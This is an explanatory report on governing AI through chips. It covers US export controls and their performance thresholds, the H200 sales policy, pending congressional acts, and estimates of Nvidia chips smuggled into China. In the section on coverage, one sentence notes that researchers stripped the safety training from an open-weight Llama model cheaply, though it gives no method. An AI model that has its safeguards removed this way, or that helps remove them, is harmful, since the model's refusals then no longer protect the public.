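# Governing AI chips and frontier models, and whether it can slow proliferation and racing between states

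## Why governments regulate AI through chips, and what "adequate" means

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI developers need. In the best-known example, the United States has used export controls since October 2022 to limit which AI chips Chinese organisations can buy. Export controls forbid sending listed goods to certain places without a government licence. Other laws set requirements for any AI model trained with more than a specified amount of computation. Further measures apply to finished models, which governments may want to test before release or keep off the market. Two recurring concerns in the debate about all these measures are that dangerous AI capabilities will spread and that rival states will race to build them.

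Chips are an indirect target, since the worry is about what a model can do and the hardware is harmless by itself. Governments start with chips because nearly everything else in AI is information, which anyone can copy easily.

### What goes into a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Data supplies the examples, algorithms determine the structure and how the weights are adjusted, and compute carries out the arithmetic. Skilled people must combine these three inputs, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper that much later work builds on, classes talent as a secondary input.

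The ingredients can partly replace one another. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute, and more compute lets researchers test more algorithms. Still, the reliable gains have come from scale. Researchers have found that a model's average error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and the number of weights grow, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. Nobody can tell from the curve when a particular skill will appear, but it has been steady enough for companies to base investments on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

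Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is given in FLOP per second, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About 50,000 A100s would need a year to do that much, running at full speed without a pause, which no real cluster manages.

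Inference means running a trained model to answer queries or carry out tasks. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but serving the public takes whole data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of AI workloads, but those date from before ChatGPT and describe the customers of Amazon and Nvidia at large. OpenAI, a frontier developer, instead split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that the final training runs, which produce the released models, used only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments. A law that counts only the final run would therefore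 have covered less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used in 2024.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The narrowest point in the supply chain is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML has sold its EUV output through 2028, according to *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026). *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) describes customers trying to secure orders for 2030. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns and which Chinese chipmakers still buy.

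The most important buyer of EUV machines is TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, TSMC held roughly 90 per cent of the foundry market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and finer in 2020, and Samsung held the rest. (The nanometre label is a generation name and no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.) These figures are old, but a new competitor would need years and many billions of dollars to build a comparable plant.

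A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so makers of AI chips put stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the same package. The main suppliers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no foundry. According to Sastry and colleagues, it had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most developers use for AI. That figure leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. To compare unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024. This compares specifications, and real performance can differ. On this measure, Google's own chips came to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at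 the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold worldwide.

China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei. Whether Huawei or Nvidia now leads in China depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Huawei ahead as a source of new computing power, based on the chips' rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports figures from the market researcher IDC that put Nvidia ahead by cards shipped in 2025, with 55 per cent against 41 per cent for all Chinese makers combined.

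The finished chips go into data centres, and five American companies own most of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. The owners don't always use the chips themselves, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the top five developers, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

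### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. They rate the other ingredients of AI and the finished model on the same scale.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
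| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, and some are firmer than others. Detectability has, if anything, grown since 2024. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that draw dozens of megawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's records, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. A satellite can find a building that size, but it cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers, so an image alone cannot establish whether a site is used for AI.

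Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it. A chip occupied by one user's job also cannot run another's at the same time. Published algorithms have neither property, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable in theory because chips can be counted and their speeds looked up, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that it is easy to measure, report and verify. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer, finds that in practice regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

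The fourth property, the small number of suppliers, supports the other three. A government that wants to track or withhold advanced chips has to deal with only a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but doubt that this would be enough for the worst risks without controls on chips. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that no authority could find every copy, and a thief who steals the weights would ignore the rules. Harm can also spread beyond the place of use: one user could obtain the design of a pathogen and post it online. Training a frontier model, unlike running one, is an industrial-scale project that happens in few places.

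They describe three ways a government could use this leverage. It could monitor AI development, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs or by keeping a register of who owns which advanced chips. It could influence who gets computing power, by subsidising computing time for universities or denying chips to a rival. It could also enforce rules, for instance by having cloud companies cut off customers who break safety rules or having chips stop working when their licence lapses. They call the enforcement ideas that depend on new hardware highly speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would bind.

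### Two risks that can pull apart

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous AI capability to more states, firms, groups or individuals. The capability might be finding exploitable flaws in software or giving useful help with a biological weapon. It spreads when another developer trains an equally capable model, when someone steals the original model's weights, or when its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

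Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will develop it first. A company that drops a safety test because a competitor might release first is racing, while one that hurries only because customers are paying is competing. Mistaken fears can also lead to racing. During the Cold War, overestimates of Soviet missile strength (the "missile gap") created strong political pressure in the United States to build more missiles.

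A measure can reduce one of these risks while increasing the other. Denying chips to a rival state is meant to slow proliferation, since a country with less compute should take longer to reach a given capability. But it also gives that country a reason to speed up work on its own chip industry, which foreign governments could not control. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026 against the MATCH Act, a proposal in the US Congress to further restrict sales of DUV machines. Dassen said the act would speed up China's development of competing technology. Zhang (2026) reported the remark in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, published in *Global Times*. Neither ASML nor the newspaper is neutral, as ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China and *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper. Defenders of the controls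 reply that China was working towards independence in chips long before 2022. The controls still give China an added incentive, but its size is disputed.

Openness may have the opposite effects, calming a race but helping a capability spread. If two states could each see how much compute the other had and roughly what it was for, neither would need to plan for the worst, and an AI version of the missile gap would be less likely. But somebody would have to collect that information, and a regulator's file on every large training run would be a target for spies. The file could show a lagging developer how much investment a capability needs, or even how to reach it. Sastry and colleagues also note that in some cases better information about a rival intensifies the race.

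### Four tests

No measure entirely removes the risk of proliferation or racing between states, so a measure counts as "adequate" here if it covers enough of the dangerous systems for long enough to matter, keeps working as the technology changes, and doesn't provoke rivals into undoing its benefits. A measure that is adequate for one risk may not help with the other.

Coverage is the extent to which a rule applies to dangerous systems and no others. Heim and Koessler point out that when a rule is based on training compute, a low threshold burdens harmless models and a high one misses harmful ones. Specialised models are hard to cover because they can be highly capable with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of a model like GPT-4. A compute threshold can also miss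 changes made after training. Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and one graphics processor.

Delay is the time a measure adds before others obtain a capability. Followers trail the leader anyway, so only the part of the gap that a control causes counts as delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model matched the cyber capabilities the closed frontier had six to seven months earlier. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If a control halves a rival's purchases, and those purchases otherwise keep growing at the same pace, the rival is nine months behind where it would have been in new compute. Its capabilities may be delayed by less than that, because it can put more effort into better algorithms. The value of the delay depends on what people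 do with it, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers have the same tools.

The effect on rivals is the hardest of the four to observe. A measure may make other states and developers hurry or hold back, but nobody can see what they would have done without it. Changes in budgets, release dates and safety practice are better evidence than speeches, since a government under export controls has a strong incentive to say that the controls have only made it stronger. The effect can also differ between rivals, as when a rule reassures one state but alarms another.

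A measure is durable if it will still work in some years' time. Part of the threat to durability is technical. Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, and each dollar buys more compute. If they learn to split a training run efficiently across many small sites, regulators will also find it harder to detect training by looking for large data centres. Sastry and colleagues point out that these trends bring older capabilities within reach of many developers, while the newest may still require so much compute that only a few can afford it. A rule can therefore still limit access to frontier capabilities after it has stopped limiting access to older ones.

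The other threat is political. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Measures that depend on new hardware may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them are in service. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as Ansari thinks advanced chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated enough for the scheme to work.

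## How limits on chip exports work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on AI chips. Before a company ships a chip abroad, it has to find out whether BIS controls that product, whether it needs a licence for that destination and buyer, and how BIS is likely to treat an application. Each step depends on a definition, and chipmakers and buyers have found gaps in most of these definitions.

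### From the product list to the licence

BIS gives every controlled product a classification number. Data-centre AI chips come under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip comes under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Without multiplying by bit length, the chip would look twice as powerful if its maker quoted its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

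The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market from the same silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370, about half the threshold.

A limit on single chips gives makers a reason to sell smaller ones that buyers can wire together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A small chip made with the same technology as a large one has a similar density, so shrinking a chip doesn't help makers avoid the controls. Controls begin at a TPP of 2,400 if the density is at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2. The H20 falls just short of meeting either condition.

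| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H100 and H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The two density tests exempt chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, but the 4,800 TPP threshold applies to all chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia had to make a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. All the tests apply to one chip at a time, so they do not limit how many chips a customer may buy. About seven H20s can do as much arithmetic as one H100, though they need more power and cabling.

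The next step is to check the chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups and is strictest with group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise other national security or missile concerns, among them much of the Middle East and Central Asia. In a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that qualifying buyers with American headquarters are excluded. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, by contrast, counts as Chinese because of where its parent is headquartered.

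Most of these chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on American equipment. Every leading foundry uses American machines and design software. An earlier version of the rule, aimed at Huawei, led TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips in 2020.

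A foundry may not know what a customer's design will be used for. BIS therefore has foundries presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list, or the foundry can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale against stated conditions. The government can move a chip from one policy to the other without changing any technical threshold, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

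### Four years of repairs

The first rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure calculated much as TPP is now and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second condition made sense for training, in which thousands of chips constantly pass results to one another. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's full arithmetic speed but slowed its link to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way.

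BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to trigger the licence requirement. It also added the density test and extended the licence requirement from China to many other countries through which chips might travel.

Nvidia next responded with the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Running a finished model, known as inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights repeatedly as it writes an answer. The H20 was therefore good at inference but still legal to export, because BIS's limits relied on a measure suited to training. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and that summer the department agreed to start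 granting licences.

The Biden administration's much broader AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system with three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota. The basic national allowance was 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Companies and governments that accepted American security conditions could get more. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time.

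The rule had the broadest coverage of these measures, since it limited quantity as well as quality and left few countries through which to reroute chips. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025, four months after the rule was issued, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No replacement system followed for a year and a half. The text stayed on the books, and exporters could not be sure which provisions still applied, because some of them restated older guidance.

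BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the control on model weights. The same document restricts chips for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan with American tools falls under US law wherever it is going, though the seller needs a licence only for some destinations.

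### Whether to sell the H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with larger and faster memory. It is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell family, whose B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and comparable chips to Chinese buyers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, sets out the terms. The exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments for use in the United States. The exporter must also identify the users, restrict resale and prevent outsiders from using the chips remotely without authorisation.

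The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan. The US Constitution forbids a tax on exports, but this detour lets the government charge a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country.

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the ceiling would let Chinese organisations buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese plants were expected to make in 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, these H200s would provide about as much computing power as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips.

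Supporters of the sales mostly argue that selling to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American chips. If they keep buying the chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next design. Money is also a motive, both for Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long wanted looser controls, and for the government, which collects the tariff.

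The simplest objection to selling the chips to China is that they are good enough to train frontier models and China is short of them. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Another objection is that once the chips are in China, American officials can do little to check that buyers follow the conditions of sale. A buyer can resell them or act as a front for somebody else, and Chinese policy mixes civilian and military industry.

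Tang and Tran also doubt that the sales create dependence, because the Chinese government decides how many of the permitted chips its companies may import. According to reports they cite, it has approved purchases selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also takes a minimum quantity of Chinese chips, and has warned companies against buying foreign chips they don't strictly need. On this reading, China uses the H200 to relieve a shortage while its own industry grows. They add that the more monitoring the United States attaches to its chips, the more reason China has to do without them, which also counts against strict conditions.

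The case for dependence looks weak, because dependence requires the cooperation of a government that has said for years that it wants the opposite. How much harm the sales would do is a separate question, and there may have been few of them so far. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), although less advanced chips earned it $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter.

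### Machines and memory

A country that cannot buy chips can try to make them, so BIS also controls chipmaking equipment and expertise. The October 2022 rule required licences for equipment bound for Chinese plants that produce logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced. It also barred Americans from helping such plants without permission, and American engineers left Chinese factories within days.

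The United States could not restrict China's access to chipmaking machines alone. American companies lead in machines that etch silicon, deposit thin films on it and inspect the results, but the lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan competes with the Americans in several other steps. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China since 2019, when Washington pressed it to withhold a licence. In 2023, after talks with the United States, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced DUV machines, extending its list in 2024. Both governments act under their own laws, and their controls have been narrower than the American ones, especially on maintenance. An American engineer sometimes needs permission to service a machine in an advanced Chinese plant when a Dutch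 or Japanese competitor might not need it.

High-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers need as much as Nvidia does, came last. In December 2024 BIS added it to the list as 3A090.c, with a threshold low enough to cover every generation then in production. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

Many analysts think that controls on chipmaking equipment constrain China more than the limits on chips do. Part of the reason is that the equipment is harder to smuggle and use. A chip fits in a suitcase and Nvidia sells millions of them, whereas an EUV machine is about the size of a bus, comes from one company that knows every customer, and needs that company's spare parts and engineers to keep running. The effects also last longer, because a plant that can't get the right machines loses all the chips they would have produced over ten years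 or more, not just one shipment.

Tang and Tran cite a production estimate that fits this view. It implies that Chinese plants would make fewer than half a million H200-class chips in 2026, despite enormous subsidies and a captive market. Equipment is probably not the only cause, since a young industry also has to learn to make complex chips with few defects. But American limits on chip sales to China would hardly matter if China could make as many good chips as it wanted.

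The controls on chipmaking machines also have a large gap. DUV machines can print finer patterns than their makers intended if the plant exposes each layer several times. This is slow and wastes more chips, but SMIC, China's leading foundry, has used the method to make processors for Huawei. ASML still sells DUV machines to China, and its existing machines there still need servicing.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

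Bills in Congress would cover both the H200 and the DUV machines. The bill on chips is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican Jim Banks introduced in April with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren among its sponsors. It uses the TPP and density thresholds already described and adds one for memory bandwidth. A chip would need a licence if it can exchange at least 1,400 gigabytes per second with its memory, whatever its TPP. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times that.

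Representative Brian Mast offered a version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept these thresholds and added a higher set, at which BIS could not license chips to China at all. It would have banned any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 is below both limits, but Blackwell chips like the B200 are not. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would have applied from the ordinary thresholds, the first of which is a TPP of 4,800. That clause is aimed at Nvidia's habit of designing a new chip to fit each new rule.

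For chips below the ban's threshold, Mast's text required BIS to send each proposed licence to Congress 30 days in advance and certify that the buyer did not and would not support China's military or intelligence services. Congress could stop the sale by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The text also cancelled existing licences. It ordered the government to determine whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, which is the main point in dispute over the H200.

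The final version is milder in at least one respect. Banks's own summary, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), describes a ban on the most advanced chips for "at least 18 months", whereas the June ban had no end date. The act would write the January 2026 policy on the H200 into law and forbid blanket licences. Before approving sales of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity or let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely. As a statute, the limits would be harder to reverse than the Diffusion Rule was. Banks presents the act as a way to win an "arms race" over superintelligence, and it would require the government to write a strategy for winning it.

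According to Faisal, the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier draft banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened this to require American permission. The United States has leverage over ASML because its machines contain American components, but using that leverage on an ally could strain the cooperation on which existing controls depend. China objected when lawmakers moved in July to attach the measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

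Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other measures try to attach them to it, not always successfully. The Gain AI Act, an earlier proposal from Banks that would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, passed the Senate in 2025 but was dropped from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the fiscal 2027 bill in July over the war in Iran, and a week later the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

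On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the text negotiated between the two chambers. The House's final version contains both acts and the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Lawmakers rallied behind the package after questioning Huang about smuggled chips at a Senate hearing. As of 9 December 2026, Congress had not yet voted on the negotiated bill but was expected to pass it within days. The president would then have to sign it.

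## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rules against them

Export controls apply to goods that cross a border. Chinese developers have still obtained American computing power through smugglers, who break US law, and by renting chips in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Finer technical thresholds don't help much with either problem, because BIS often already restricts the chips involved.

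### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

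Epoch AI estimated the trade from both ends. On the export side, its researchers added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion is detected, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption matters most, because the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

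Selling the chips is legal in China, so journalists have been able to interview dealers there. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely annual sales of each (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of about 700,000. The headline estimate combines the export-side and Chinese-side methods and gives more weight to the export side.

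The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates into H100-equivalents:

| Estimate (90 per cent range) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
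|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed its model of the dealers from CNAS. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also make up about nine-tenths of the documented total on the export side. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out not to have gone to China, the lower half of Epoch AI's range would look much more likely.

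Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures from two countries rarely match, because officials classify and value goods differently, but a $3.2 billion gap is very large. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that amount would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents.

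Individual shipments are much harder to find in public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and says its totals are almost certainly too low.

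Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025. Its researchers suggest that smuggling may have slowed since then, because investigators disrupted several large operations and the United States loosened the rules on legal sales. But the looser rules may have made little difference, because few H200s seem to have been sold under them.

### The prosecutions and Megaspeed

The US Justice Department indicted several Supermicro employees. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to a company that could not have housed so many, and that brokers sent most of the servers on to China. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for the servers that reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. When Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026, courts had not yet tested most of the allegations on it. One exception was the much smaller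 Hao Global case, in which a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

Prosecutions have continued. In November 2026, prosecutors charged a Chinese national in connection with 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. On 8 December, the Justice Department announced charges against three technology executives. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) connects these charges with the earlier Supermicro allegations. One of the accused, Shuwei Shao, heads a Chinese electronics company and works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

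Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It was an official Nvidia partner with priority access to chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors in hardware worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed says it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously" and has announced an audit of its inventory.

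The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected its premises with Singapore police. This timeline comes from a government statement quoted in Tang's Associated Press report, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Singapore has investigated whether exporters made false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether a local Megaspeed unit sent chips on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

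Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he knew nothing about her being one. Singapore has barred her from re-entering the country after she gave inaccurate information to police, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). The newspaper also reports that his resignation followed news of a second affair, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him.

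Nvidia had reinstated him by 30 November. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) describes the company's promise, made just before he testified to Congress, to do more about compliance. The government relies heavily on that compliance work because Nvidia knows its customers far better than BIS does, but Nvidia also profits from each sale.

### What BIS has to enforce the rules with

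BIS is a small agency for this job. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and its few hundred employees handle export controls on every kind of product. It then had one export control officer abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia.

Members of both parties have since protested proposed cuts to the BIS budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (2026). In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand records on what she regards as a failure to enforce the chip controls. Her account is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

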